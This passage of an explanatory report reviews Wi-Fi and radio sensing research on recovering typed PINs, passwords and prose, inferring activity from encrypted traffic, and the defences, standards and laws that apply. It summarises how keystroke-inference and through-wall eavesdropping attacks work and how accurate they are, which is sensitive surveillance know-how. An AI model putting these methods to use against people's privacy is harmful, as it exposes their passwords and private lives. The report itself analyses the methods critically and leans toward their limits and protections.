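Recovering sound from vibrations is a different task with stricter physical requirements. Telephone-quality speech contains frequencies up to about 3,400 cycles a second, so capturing it takes at least 6,800 measurements a second, hundreds of times the rate of BFI reports in LeakyBeam's main test. The vibrations are also tiny. If a surface moves by 10 micrometres, the length of the reflected path changes by at most 20 micrometres, which shifts the phase by about 0.12 degrees at 5.2 GHz and 1.8 degrees at 77 GHz.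 This difference is another reason why a radar's success with sound would be weak evidence that household Wi-Fi could do the same.

### How to test for invented detail

A system can produce a good-looking output whether it recovers a detail from the signal or fills it in from what it learned in training. To find out which happened, researchers can change a detail that nothing else in the scene predicts and check whether the output changes with it.

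For example, a coin toss could decide whether a seated person holds up two fingers or three. The person keeps the same position otherwise, and the training data contain both gestures equally often. Writing $d$ for the detail, $x$ for the signal and $c$ for everything else that the model knows, the question is whether

$$P(d \mid x, c) \ne P(d \mid c)$$

The coin makes $P(d \mid c)$ one half. The researchers then score only the fingers, because a good score for the whole picture could hide complete failure on the hand. If the output shows the right number in at least 18 of 20 trials, the result is unlikely to be luck, since guessing would do that well in only about one in 5,000 sets of 20 trials. They can also give the model a recording from another trial. If the output still matches the current gesture just as often, the model must be getting the answer from something other than the signal.

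None of the pose and image studies above ran this test on a small detail, but several come close. Ramesh and Nishio held the signal fixed and changed the text instead, which showed that some visible details came from the text. The rare poses that Geng and colleagues' model got wrong are also informative, though the researchers didn't choose them for this purpose.

The evidence that models recover position is better. Jia and colleagues recorded people at five points in each room and held out one point at a time. Their model's error at the held-out point rose only from 137 to 145 mm. A model that placed people only at points from its training data would presumably have done much worse, so the output seems to have reflected where the person actually was.

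Hou and Ohtsuki's study comes closest to the full test, and it found the opposite. The average pelvis position in the fourth room of MM-Fi was 278 mm from the average in the three training rooms, but the average predicted position moved by 13 mm. The model kept placing people about where they had stood in training, and the error wasn't visible in the skeletons it produced.

Part of that 278 mm may come from a difference between the rooms' coordinate systems, which the model couldn't infer from CSI, but the position in the output still came mainly from the training rooms. In a separate test, Hou and Ohtsuki gave the model labelled recordings of one person in the fourth room, and its average joint error for nine other people there fell from 291 to 243 mm.

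## Why typed text and intent are much harder to recover

WiKI-Eve, the passive PIN attack from 2023, identified 88.9% of keys on a phone's number pad but only 40% on a letter keyboard. Hu and colleagues used the same experimental settings for both and collected more data for the keyboard, so the drop seems to come from the keyboard itself.

### From ten keys to a full keyboard

A phone's number pad has three keys across the screen, while its letter keyboard has ten. Fingers therefore follow more similar paths to neighbouring letters than to neighbouring digits, and disturb the signal in more similar ways. They also move shorter distances between letters, so the disturbance from one tap overlaps with that from the next.

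The keyboard test used 4,000 predefined passwords on a banking app's keyboard. The passwords were six, eight or ten characters long and contained only digits and lower-case letters. For the six-character passwords, WiKI-Eve's first guess was right 12% of the time, and one of its first 100 guesses was right 32% of the time.

Those results are surprisingly good for a model that gets 40% of keys right. If errors on the six characters were independent, the first guess would be right only $0.4^6 \approx 0.4\%$ of the time. The errors may have clustered, so that the model identified a few passwords almost perfectly and most of them badly. Some passwords may also have appeared in both the training and test data, in which case the model had already been trained on their key sequences. Hu and colleagues don't explain the gap, so the 32% deserves some caution.

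The model also needed much more training data for the keyboard than for the number pad. It identified 6% of keys when trained on 1,000 passwords and needed 4,000 to reach 40%. Capital letters and symbols would make the task even harder, because typing them requires key combinations or a switch to a second layout. The paper reports no keyboard test in a new room or with a new person.

### WiKey and its ten typists

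Research on computer keyboards began earlier. In 2015, *Keystroke Recognition Using WiFi Signals*, by Ali, Liu and colleagues, presented WiKey as the first system to recognise keystrokes with ordinary Wi-Fi devices. Its abstract reports 96.4% accuracy for single keys and 93.5% for keys in a "continuously typed sentence".

Both figures come from one of the ten typists, who supplied 80 labelled presses of every key, while the other nine each supplied 30. The 96.4% figure covers only letters.

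| Test | One typist, 80 presses per key | All ten typists, 30 presses per key |
|---|---|---|
| Single letters | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Single letters, digits and space bar | 89.7% | 82.9% |
| Letters within sentences | 93.5% | 77.4% |

The averages are still impressive for 26 to 37 possible keys, but WiKey achieved them under favourable conditions. Recording one person's 1,110 labelled keystrokes, 30 for each of 37 keys, took about two hours. The researchers trained and tested each person's model on that person's typing from a single day. The keyboard and both Wi-Fi devices stayed in place, and the only other person in the room was the experimenter.

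The typists kept their heads and bodies fairly still and pressed one key at a time, usually about a second apart. Nine typed a single sentence twice, and the tenth typed five sentences five times each. They left out the spaces, so the system never had to find where each word ended.

Ali and colleagues reported that the signal for the same key changed shape when they moved or turned the receiving laptop. It also changed from one day to the next, which they attributed to inconsistent typing. They concluded that WiKey needed new training in each setting. They thought recordings from many people might eventually let a model recover what a stranger types, but called this "extremely challenging".

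Even in these conditions, WiKey failed to notice some keystrokes. It often missed keys such as A, D, F and J, which typists reach with very little finger movement. Overall it detected about 97.5% of keystrokes, which sounds close to perfect. If the misses were independent, though, it would detect every keystroke in a 30-character line only

$$0.975^{30} \approx 47\%$$

of the time. For the typist it handled worst, the detection rate was 91.8%, which brings the figure down to about 8%. A PIN attacker who finds five taps knows that one is missing. Someone reading a message of unknown length doesn't, and every character after the gap ends up one place out of line.

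Typing speed makes this worse. At five keystrokes a second, the next finger sets off before the last one has finished moving. The phone in the PINsight study by Kortz and colleagues sent about 18 BFI reports a second, which would leave

$$\frac{18}{5} = 3.6$$

reports for each key. WiKey took 2,500 measurements a second while people typed about one key a second, so it had roughly 700 times as many per key. Ali and colleagues found that moving hands and fingers made the signal fluctuate at about 3 to 80 cycles a second. Eighteen reports a second can trace fluctuations only up to nine.

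We know of no later study that tested a full keyboard with Wi-Fi alone and deliberately changed the room, the device positions or the typist, though one may exist. The closest evidence is for PINs. Kortz and colleagues found that accuracy held up well in new rooms but dropped substantially when the devices were moved.

### Small errors in long strings

As with PINs, if a system reads each character correctly with probability $p$ and errors are independent, it reads $n$ characters in a row correctly with probability $p^n$, which falls quickly as $n$ grows.

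| Accuracy per character | Six characters all correct | Twelve all correct | Thirty all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4% | 0.002% | Practically never |
| 77% | 21% | 4% | 0.04% |
| 87% | 43% | 19% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 74% | 54% | 21% |
| 99% | 94% | 89% | 74% |

The 77% row is close to WiKey's average for sentences. The 87% row uses PINsight's per-digit accuracy in one new room, which is generous for text because that model chose among only ten keys. At 87%, a 30-character line would contain about four errors. Readers can often understand a sentence with four wrong letters, but a password with one wrong character will not work.

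A long password also leaves less room for near misses. There are $10^6$ six-digit PINs. A random 12-character password drawn from the 94 letters, digits and symbols on an English keyboard is one of

$$94^{12} \approx 5\times10^{23}$$

possibilities. An attacker with 100 guesses can try all 54 PINs that differ from the model's first choice in one digit. For the password, $12 \times 93 = 1{,}116$ strings differ from the first choice in one character, so 100 guesses cover less than a tenth of them. A model with good second choices would do better than that comparison suggests, because it would try the likeliest substitutions first.

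### What language can repair

Prose is easier to recover than these numbers imply because most strings of letters aren't sentences. Of the about 11.9 million possible five-letter strings, only a few thousand are English words. Someone who reads "qyick brown fox" can correct the second letter without looking at the signal again.

A program that reconstructs text can do the same by combining two kinds of evidence:

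$$P(\text{text}\mid\text{signal}) \propto P(\text{signal}\mid\text{text}) \times P(\text{text})$$

The first factor on the right is how well the signal fits a piece of text, and the second is how likely anyone is to write that text. For prose, the second factor varies enormously and rules out nearly all the texts that fit the signal. For a random password, it is the same for every string, so all the evidence has to come from the signal.

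*Wireless Training-free Keystroke Inference Attack and Defense* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2022) showed how much knowledge of language can help in recovering typed text. The system used CSI but no labelled recordings of typing. It grouped keystrokes that seemed to come from the same key, much as WINK does with the taps in a PIN, and looked for words with the same pattern of repeats. In "sense", for example, the first and fourth letters match, and so do the second and fifth. No other word among the 1,500 most common in English has that pattern.

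Most short words are less distinctive. The list contains 112 three-letter words that fit the pattern of "the". In one test sentence, "The boy was there when the sun rose", the number of possible readings first grew as the system added words, because "the", "boy" and "was" share no letters. It then shrank as letters recurred.

| Words read so far | Possible readings |
|---|---|
| The | 112 |
| The boy | 6,944 |
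| The boy was | 210,963 |
| The boy was there | 3,304 |
| The boy was there when | 99 |
| The whole sentence | 15 |

After four more sentences, two readings of the whole passage remained, one with a boy there when the sun rose and the other with a box.

The letter Y appears only once in those five sentences and X doesn't appear at all, so no other word could show whether the person had typed X or Y. Both readings are good English, so someone who saw only the wrong one would have no reason to doubt it. By the paper's count, 97.6% of the words in the wrong reading were correct.

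Across 100 news articles, the system recovered about 82% of words after 50 words of typing and about 95% after 150. In another test, ten volunteers typed passages that the researchers hadn't seen. The system recovered more than 80% of the words once a passage was 28 words long, and more than 94% after 40 words.

These results are the best evidence that channel measurements can be enough to recover ordinary prose, but they came from favourable conditions. The researchers used laboratory radios and controlled both the transmitter and the receiver, which sat under the desk, half a metre from the keyboard. The method also assumes that people press one key at a time. In the paper's sample recording, the five keystrokes of "sense" are spread over several seconds, whereas a fast typist would take about one second. A passive observer who collects a few BFI reports per keystroke from outside has much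 less data to compare.

### Fluent mistakes

Correction can also replace a correct reading with a wrong one. Suppose the signal fits "box" twice as well as "boy", but "boy" is ten times as likely in that sentence. The program will choose "boy", because the combined odds favor it five to one. That choice is sensible and will usually be right, but it introduces an error if the person typed "box".

The risk of error is greatest for details that the rest of the sentence doesn't predict. A language model can detect that a word is missing from "meet me the station", but it can't reliably choose between "at 7" and "at 8", or between "Dan" and "Dana". An eavesdropper probably wants those details more than the words around them. Average accuracy over all words hides these errors, because names, times and sums of money make up a small share of most messages.

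Generated pictures have the same problem, since a face in them may come from the training photographs. A wrong time in a message can be harder to notice than a wrong face, because the time looks like any other, while the face may look odd to people who know who lives in the room.

Language patterns can't correct errors in a guess at a random password, but they can help an attacker learn what each key's signal looks like while someone types prose. The attacker can then use those signals to narrow down what the person types next, including a password. Yang and colleagues report that in the best case this reduced the possibilities for a nine-character password from about 31 quadrillion to 42. The attacker needs enough prose from the same person at the same keyboard, and nothing that significantly affects the signal can move before the person types the password.

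### RadKey read text with a hidden sensor

*RadKey* (Wang, Qian and Zeng, 2026), the most striking recent result on typed text, describes an attack that can read typing from the other side of a wall, but the attack doesn't use Wi-Fi measurements. Someone must first hide a small device under the victim's desk. The device senses the vibration and sound of the keys, and a radio elsewhere picks up its signal.

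Ten people typed on five keyboards and laptops. They entered prose, such as emails and news excerpts, and other material, such as passwords, email addresses and computer commands. RadKey used a language model to correct the prose, and its keystroke recogniser learned from those corrections as it ran.

| Material | Accuracy without the language model | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 84.8% | 97.7% |
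| Passwords, addresses, commands and similar | 80.1% | 88.3% |

Learning from the prose people typed, which made up 86.7% of the entries, improved recovery of passwords and similar material. If errors were independent, the chance of recovering a 12-character string perfectly would rise from about 7% to 22%. That may be too high for truly random passwords, since email addresses and commands have some predictable structure.

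The language model mattered most when the signal was poor. With the radio 8 metres from the hidden device and furniture in between, RadKey's character error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra characters, was 23.7% without the language model and 5.1% with it. In another experiment, using the language model only to correct the finished text lowered the error rate from 10.8% to 6.7%. The rate fell to 1.5% when the keystroke recogniser also learned from the corrections, so much of the gain came from better keystroke recognition and some from knowledge of English.

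For the through-wall test, the researchers put 15 cm of concrete between the room and the radio outside. They describe the accuracy as high and show results for individual keys in a chart, but give no overall percentage.

RadKey uses a hidden device that responds to each key striking the keyboard, and a radio link carries that information out of the room. CSI and BFI, by contrast, change when a hand changes the radio path. In this respect RadKey is closer to a hidden microphone than to Wi-Fi sensing, and it doesn't show that ordinary Wi-Fi measurements carry text. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has had access to the desk at least once and knows the make and model of the keyboard. They note that someone could find the device by looking for it, or detect the radio activity.

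RadKey recognised keystrokes from people who weren't in its training data, so differences between typists aren't a fundamental barrier when the signal is good enough. This weakens one reason to think typing is safe from Wi-Fi sensing. Wi-Fi seems to be limited instead by how little of each keystroke reaches the measurements, and how much that trace changes when something moves.

### Conditions the keyboard studies left out

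WiKey's tests excluded anyone walking nearby. They also used a single keyboard, although Ali and colleagues expected a keyboard's size and layout to affect accuracy. The passwords in the WiKI-Eve test had at most ten characters, while Hu and colleagues cite evidence that over a fifth of people may use longer ones.

Yang and colleagues, who tried to do without training, explain that it is fragile because moving a laptop or pushing a keyboard tray in slightly can invalidate earlier recordings. People also change how heavily they type. An attacker would then need new labelled recordings while the owner is back in control of the keyboard. Their method avoids this problem by starting afresh with each passage, but it still needs the signals to stay consistent while the person types the first few dozen words.

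Several of these gaps would occur together in an attack on a stranger. Scores from different studies are also hard to compare because, as Kortz and colleagues point out, research groups record their own data and only partly document the conditions. Results for full keyboards are even harder to compare because one group counts correct keys, another counts correct words, and a third uses a language model to improve the output before scoring it.

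### What somebody means to do

An observer infers intent from behaviour and context. A person who packs a suitcase may be going on holiday, visiting a sick parent or leaving a partner. The packing alone isn't enough to tell which, but someone who knows about an argument the night before may guess.

The same kind of reasoning that applies to text can show what a sensor contributes. For two possible intentions $a$ and $b$, and a measurement $x$,

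$$\frac{P(a\mid x)}{P(b\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid a)}{P(x\mid b)} \times \frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

Wi-Fi measurements help reveal intent only if people with different intentions move differently. Suppose that one in 200 people who are packing is leaving a partner, and that everyone packs the same way. Even if a detector identified packing perfectly, the probability that a person it detected was leaving a partner would still be one in 200.

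Intentions do sometimes affect movement. A person who means to go out may put on shoes and walk towards the door, so a system could predict a few seconds ahead that they will leave. Predicting the next action is useful, but it doesn't reveal why they are going or what they plan to do when they arrive.

None of the CSI and BFI systems described so far outputs an intention. One that did would be hard to test, because a researcher can check whether a volunteer pressed K but usually has to take the volunteer's word for what they meant to do. Laboratory volunteers also follow instructions, so a recording labelled "about to steal something" would show how people move when asked to play a thief.

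An observer may learn more about what people are doing from their devices' encrypted traffic. Someone working at a laptop and someone watching television may both be sitting almost still, so their effects on the radio path can be similar, but their devices send and receive different amounts of data at different times. Although encryption hides the contents of the packets, the observer can still see which device is sending, count the packets and measure the signal strength.

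In the bachelor's thesis *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors*, Burgiel (2025) tested what a neighbour could learn from encrypted Wi-Fi traffic and Bluetooth announcements. One room of a five-room flat stood in for the neighbour's home, and the other rooms contained smart-home devices, phones and computers. Burgiel could detect when media devices were in use, infer when the occupant was sleeping, working or watching something, and sketch the approximate layout of the flat. In a case study, Burgiel also tracked a guest's phone through an evening visit and into the next morning.

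These inferences don't depend on how the body changes the radio path. They are less detailed than a transcript of someone's messages, but they may be more revealing than a list of movements. For example, the occupant may have wanted to keep an overnight guest private. The evidence comes from a single flat, so it doesn't show how often a neighbour's inferences would be right elsewhere.

Even here, inferring purpose from activity requires assumptions. Burgiel gives the example of steady computer traffic during working hours, which implies that somebody works from home. A student attending online lectures or an employee looking for another job could produce much the same pattern. A neighbour who already knew that the person was unhappy at work might correctly guess that they were job hunting, but could not have learned this from the traffic alone.

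## Technical protections, standards and law

Encrypting a household's internet traffic does not stop Wi-Fi sensing. Sun and colleagues trace the leak to the way bodies interact with radio waves, which does not depend on what the packets contain. Protections have to change something else, such as the radio path, the reports that devices send back, the way people enter a PIN, or the recordings that a company keeps.

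### Disturbing the radio path

A home can hide movement without losing its connection, because communication and sensing need different things from the channel. Suppose a device in the home repeats each Wi-Fi signal, which adds an artificial route $G$ to the real channel $H$. The receiver then gets

$$Y = (H + G)X + N$$

The receiver estimates the sum $H + G$ from the training field, which is enough to recover the data $X$. An observer who wants to follow a person has to separate $H$ from $G$. This is difficult if $G$ keeps changing at random, because a change in the measured channel could come from either the person or the device.

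In outline, AntiSense monitors the channel for activity and then transmits a slightly altered copy of the current Wi-Fi frame over the original, as Dimieva explains in *Wi-Fi as a Sensor*, a bachelor's thesis that compares 26 papers on defences. Aegis adds low-power random noise instead. IRShield uses a panel that can change how it reflects radio waves, switching to a new random pattern as often as every 5 milliseconds, and transmits nothing itself. RF-Protect uses a reflector to imitate people who aren't there.

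Dimieva rates the loss of network speed as low for added noise and negligible for reflecting surfaces, but the remaining information leak as moderate for both. For example, an observer may still detect presence or movement through the noise. The thesis gives ratings rather than percentages and draws them from separate studies, so readers can't use them to tell which defence would work best in a particular home.

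The speed rating for surfaces may also be too generous for a router that uses beamforming. At the report rates in the LeakyBeam tests, a surface that changed every 5 milliseconds would change about a dozen times or more between reports, so the router would often aim its signal using an outdated measurement.

These defences have the big advantage of altering the channel itself, so in principle they affect both the CSI that an outsider measures and the BFI that a phone reports. But they can disable a fall detector or burglar alarm that the household wants. Dimieva describes a way to avoid this, in which the transmitter adds a secret pattern that authorised receivers can subtract. Somebody then has to decide who gets the secret, and the router's operator would probably be included. Most of these defences also need extra hardware or modified firmware.

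### Scrambling the report

Xiao and colleagues designed a defence against their own attack that changes only the access point. Before sending the test frame, the access point mixes the signals from its antennas using a secret matrix $Q$, which changes over time. The device therefore measures $HQ$ instead of $H$, and splits it in the usual way:

$$HQ = U\,\Sigma\,V^{\dagger}Q = U\,\Sigma\,(Q^{\dagger}V)^{\dagger}$$

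The client device sends $Q^{\dagger}V$ as an ordinary report. The access point multiplies this by $Q$, which cancels $Q^{\dagger}$ and leaves $V$, which it needs to aim its signal. A listener who doesn't know $Q$ sees reports that fluctuate whether or not anyone is moving.

This defence cut LeakyBeam's accuracy from 89.7% to about 51%, close to chance, with a similar drop on all eight access points. The researchers simulated the effect on network speed at three signal-to-noise ratios.

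| Signal-to-noise ratio | No beamforming | Ordinary beamforming | Beamforming with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.7 dB | 14 Mbps | 309 Mbps | 309 Mbps |
| 22.7 dB | 279 Mbps | 310 Mbps | 310 Mbps |
| 24.7 dB | 310 Mbps | 310 Mbps | 310 Mbps |

Even at the lowest ratio, scrambling reduced the speed by less than 0.04%. This small loss occurs because the device rounds the scrambled angles and the access point can't undo the rounding exactly.

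The table also gives an idea of what a household would lose by turning off beamforming, which would stop the reports. It would lose nothing with a strong signal and almost everything with the weakest one. But the simulation held the transmission rate fixed. A real router would switch to a slower, more reliable rate before losing 95% of its packets, so the true loss would be smaller.

Scrambling works with existing phones and laptops, so it is easier to introduce than a defence that needs new software at both ends. The evidence that it protects people is narrower than the evidence that it adds little overhead. The 51% figure comes from LeakyBeam, an attack built for ordinary reports, so it doesn't show how well scrambling would withstand an attack designed against it. The access point also knows $Q$, so scrambling doesn't protect the household from whoever controls the router.

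### Fewer reports, false reports and noisier reports

Sending BFI reports less often would help more against occupancy detection than against identification. LeakyBeam's accuracy in detecting occupancy fell once an access point produced fewer than about five reports a second, but Todt and colleagues found that removing most of the reports barely reduced their ability to identify walkers. Engineers already have a separate reason to send fewer reports, which is to save airtime. Geraci and colleagues calculate that a report for 16 antennas and 16 data streams on a 320 MHz channel would take up about 23 kilobytes and 7 milliseconds of airtime, even with the strongest compression that the standard allows.

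Xiao and colleagues also considered hiding real reports among fake ones. If the phone sent the fakes, the router might use one to aim its signal, which would degrade the connection. If the router sent them, a listener might recognise them because they arrived by a different radio path from the phone's reports.

A phone could instead add randomness to its genuine reports. Seif, Kludze and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Activity Leakage in Wi-Fi CSI Feedback*, replace the usual rounding of each angle with a partly random choice designed to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about its input. In its standard form, for any two inputs $a$ and $a'$ that the guarantee covers and any output $q$,

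$$P(q \mid a) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(q \mid a')$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a given report is at most about 1.1 times as likely under one angle as under the other.

The scheme starts from a rule that chooses between the two permitted values on either side of the true angle. Such a rule can hide small changes, but a change that spans many steps still shows. Movement also produces a series of reports, and in the worst case their values of $\varepsilon$ add up. Ten seconds at ten reports a second, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for each report, gives a total of 10. The limit on the ratio is then $e^{10}$, about 22,000, which guarantees the household very little, although a listener may learn far less than the limit allows.

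Seif and colleagues report strong privacy and little loss of beamforming performance in simulations. Their simulated channel supplied 1,000 measurements a second, many times what LeakyBeam overheard in homes. The test was demanding in one respect, because the simulated attacker had unusually good data, but the channel had only two antennas at one end and one at the other. Phones and laptops would need new software, because they do the rounding.

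### Encrypted reports and IEEE 802.11bi

Encrypting the reports would stop a listener without the key from reading them, but Wi-Fi devices have sent them unencrypted to save time. In one common procedure, a device in the 5 GHz band has to start its reply 16 millionths of a second after the test frame. In another, the access point sends a trigger frame first, which gives the device longer to prepare and encrypt its reply. Kneckt and Sun therefore proposed in *TX Capablities of Robust Beamforming* (2025) that devices declare separately whether they can encrypt each kind of report.

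They made this proposal for 802.11bi, a privacy amendment to the Wi-Fi standard. In March 2025 its technical editor confirmed in *11bi D1.0 editorial comments* that the amendment encrypts beamforming and CSI reports (Huang, 2025). The IEEE 802.11 working group, which writes the Wi-Fi standards, published the amendment on 23 October 2026 after several more drafts.

Current Wi-Fi standards include a way to protect feedback, but a household can't assume that its devices use it. *Proposed spec texts for protected version of unicast management frames* (Huang, Alexander and colleagues, 2022) contains the original requirement, which was for an "optional" protected version between an access point and a device that has joined its network. Under Kneckt and Sun's proposed text, reports would be encrypted only if both ends supported it, and a device that supported neither kind of encrypted report would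 send only unencrypted ones. The final wording may differ in detail from these drafts. IEEE normally makes its Wi-Fi standards free to download six months after publication, which would be late April 2027.

Most devices in use today predate the amendment, and Xiao and colleagues call updating them a formidable task because there are billions. One old television can be enough for occupancy detection. If 80% of devices supported encryption, independently of one another, a home with ten of them would be fully protected only

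$$0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$$

of the time, even with a new router. A router could refuse to request open reports from older devices, at the cost of beamforming to them.

Kortz and colleagues raise a different objection, that encrypting BFI still leaves CSI exposed to anyone who can measure it directly. This matters a great deal for a PIN attacker at the next table, but less for a listener in the street, who would have to go back to measuring a weak signal through a wall and would lose much of the range that BFI gives. The router's operator would keep full access to the reports, because the router has to decrypt them to use them.

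### IEEE 802.11bf makes sensing a standard feature

A different amendment, 802.11bf, adds sensing to Wi-Fi. IEEE approved it on 28 May 2025 and published it on 26 September 2025 (IEEE, 2025), though some press coverage in 2026 still called it forthcoming. It covers frequencies between 1 and 7.125 GHz, which include the ordinary Wi-Fi bands, and frequencies above 45 GHz.

The 802.11bf amendment gives devices a common way to arrange, take and report measurements. Braga and colleagues describe a passive mode that uses existing traffic and an active mode that sends packets specifically for sensing. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE 802.11bf Aims to Enable a New Application of WLAN Technology* lists aims including home security, energy management and care for elderly people. The amendment doesn't specify a model that recognises falls or faces, so companies have to build those themselves using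 the measurements.

The covert attacks described earlier do not need 802.11bf, because they use signals and reports that Wi-Fi already sends. But if manufacturers adopt the amendment widely, more devices in the home will be able to supply measurements in a standard form, and an attacker who takes over a television may no longer need it to contain one of the few chips that release CSI.

The committee discussed this kind of risk while writing the amendment. *An Overview on IEEE 802.11bf* distinguishes between a listener who overhears the measurement reports and one who receives the sensing signals and makes their own measurements. For the reports, IEEE 802.11 (2022) adopted a requirement that sensing messages have both public and protected versions. Protected messages can keep an outsider from reading the results, but because a public version also exists, encryption depends on how devices use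 the standard.

The signals are harder to protect because the standard publishes the training pattern $X$, so a listener can estimate $H$ from $Y = HX + N$. An earlier amendment, for measuring the distance between devices, lets the devices agree on a secret $X$ in advance, so that a listener knows neither $H$ nor $X$. Few products advertise support for it. According to IEEE 802.11's *Offline sensing security requirements session*, participants in 802.11bf discussed protecting the signals in 2022 and agreed that it made no sense to adopt any mechanism until they understood the threats.

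The published amendment also contains a notice about data privacy, but it is general. IEEE tells users to evaluate its standards for privacy and data ownership themselves, and says that following a standard doesn't mean they are following the law. Braga and colleagues still list privacy and anonymisation among the problems for future work to solve.

### Changing how people enter a PIN

A keypad that rearranges its digits for every entry protects against PIN inference however good the signal is. The attacker can learn which positions the finger touched but not which digits were there, unless they can also see the screen. Positions still reveal repeated digits if the layout stays the same during an entry. For a PIN with six different digits, that leaves

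$$10 \times 9 \times 8 \times 7 \times 6 \times 5 = 151{,}200$$

possibilities, so 100 guesses at a randomly chosen PIN would succeed less than 0.1% of the time. Unlike the drop in accuracy that PINsight found when typing shifted slightly, this protection would hold even if the model identified every position perfectly.

Shuffling the digits on a keypad slows typing because people have to look for each one, and a blind person who has learned the layout by touch may not be able to use the keypad at all. Shuffling a full letter keyboard would be much worse.

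Fingerprint or face login avoids the taps of PIN entry, but phones usually still require the PIN after a restart or several failed scans, so people still enter it occasionally. Neither measure protects against occupancy detection or recognition by gait.

### Adding noise to stored data

A company may want to share recordings with a cloud service or with researchers without revealing whose they are. In *Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing*, Yilmaz, Aksoy and colleagues (2025) convert CSI into spectrograms, cap the size of each value, and add random noise before releasing them. They add less noise to the parts that matter most for the intended task and more to the rest, which may contain clues about the person or the room.

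They tested this on activities, body poses and breathing, mostly with $\varepsilon$ between 0.5 and 2. For the same overall privacy guarantee, their method kept more accuracy than spreading the noise evenly, and it substantially reduced successful guesses about identity and location. The improvement over evenly spread noise doesn't show that the method loses little accuracy overall.

Differential privacy has an unavoidable cost here because it limits useful inferences along with harmful ones. If the guarantee covers a whole recording, and the recording shows one of two equally likely activities, no model can identify the activity correctly more often than

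$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

apart from a tiny allowance that noise of this kind usually needs. That is 62% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 88% at $\varepsilon = 2$. A fall detector that was wrong 12% of the time would be of little use. Accuracy can be higher if the guarantee covers something smaller, such as one short stretch of a recording, but then it promises the person less. A claim of differential privacy therefore means little until the company specifies both $\varepsilon$ and what the guarantee covers.

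Adding noise to recordings before release also leaves the originals unchanged. A household has to trust the company to delete them, and the method doesn't protect against someone who makes their own recordings from outside the home.

### When a company needs consent

Applying the main European and American rules to Wi-Fi sensing takes some inference, because they were not written for it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data to include behavioural characteristics that can identify a person, and gait fits that definition. Article 9 prohibits processing such data to uniquely identify a person unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

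A European provider that wanted its routers to recognise family members by how they walk would therefore probably need each person's explicit consent. The account holder couldn't consent on behalf of an adult lodger or guest. A motion alert that doesn't identify anyone falls outside the biometric rule, though the GDPR's ordinary requirements still apply if the record relates to an identifiable person. Article 9 also covers health data, which could include a log of someone's falls or breathing.

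The EU AI Act adds rules for remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement, typically from a distance, by comparing their biometric data with stored data. Its introductory text lists gait as an example of a biometric feature. The Act bans police from using such systems in real time in public places, with exceptions for serious cases such as searching for abduction victims. It classifies systems that identify people after a delay as high-risk, which brings obligations but no outright ban.

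These rules may only partly cover Todt and colleagues' example of a café router that recognises protesters. The ban would seem to apply if police matched the recordings to a list of names as people walked past. It is less clear whether it would apply if the system only detected that the same unnamed person had returned, because the Act defines identification as establishing who somebody is.

### When nobody asks

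A stranger who listens from a parked car won't ask for consent, so encrypted or scrambled reports offer more protection against this kind of observer than a right to refuse. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, but in *Ryneš* (2014) the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. A neighbour who monitored somebody else's home would probably not be exempt either. Enforcement would be difficult, however, because LeakyBeam leaves no trace on the network, and the household would have no reason to complain unless it found the equipment or the recordings.

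The closest U.S. Supreme Court case on sensing inside a home is *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents had pointed a thermal imager at a house from the street to look for heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. The Court held, five to four, that this was a search, which normally requires a warrant. Its rule covers devices "not in general public use" that reveal details of a home police could otherwise have learned only by entering it.

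Police who used Wi-Fi to find out whether anyone was home would learn the kind of detail that *Kyllo* protects. The majority opinion also mentions research on radar that can see through walls. Prosecutors could reply that laptops and Wi-Fi receivers are in general public use, which the thermal imager was not. A defendant could answer that the relevant device is the sensing system, which few people own. Prosecutors might also argue that the household's own devices broadcast the reports into the street. The *Kyllo* majority rejected a similar argument from the government, that the imager only detected heat leaving the outside of the house.

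*Kyllo* limits only the government, so it offers no protection from a burglar or a neighbour. Because it concerned a device that the agents used themselves, it also doesn't settle whether police need a warrant for motion records that a company already holds. Comcast's terms allow it to disclose such records in an investigation.
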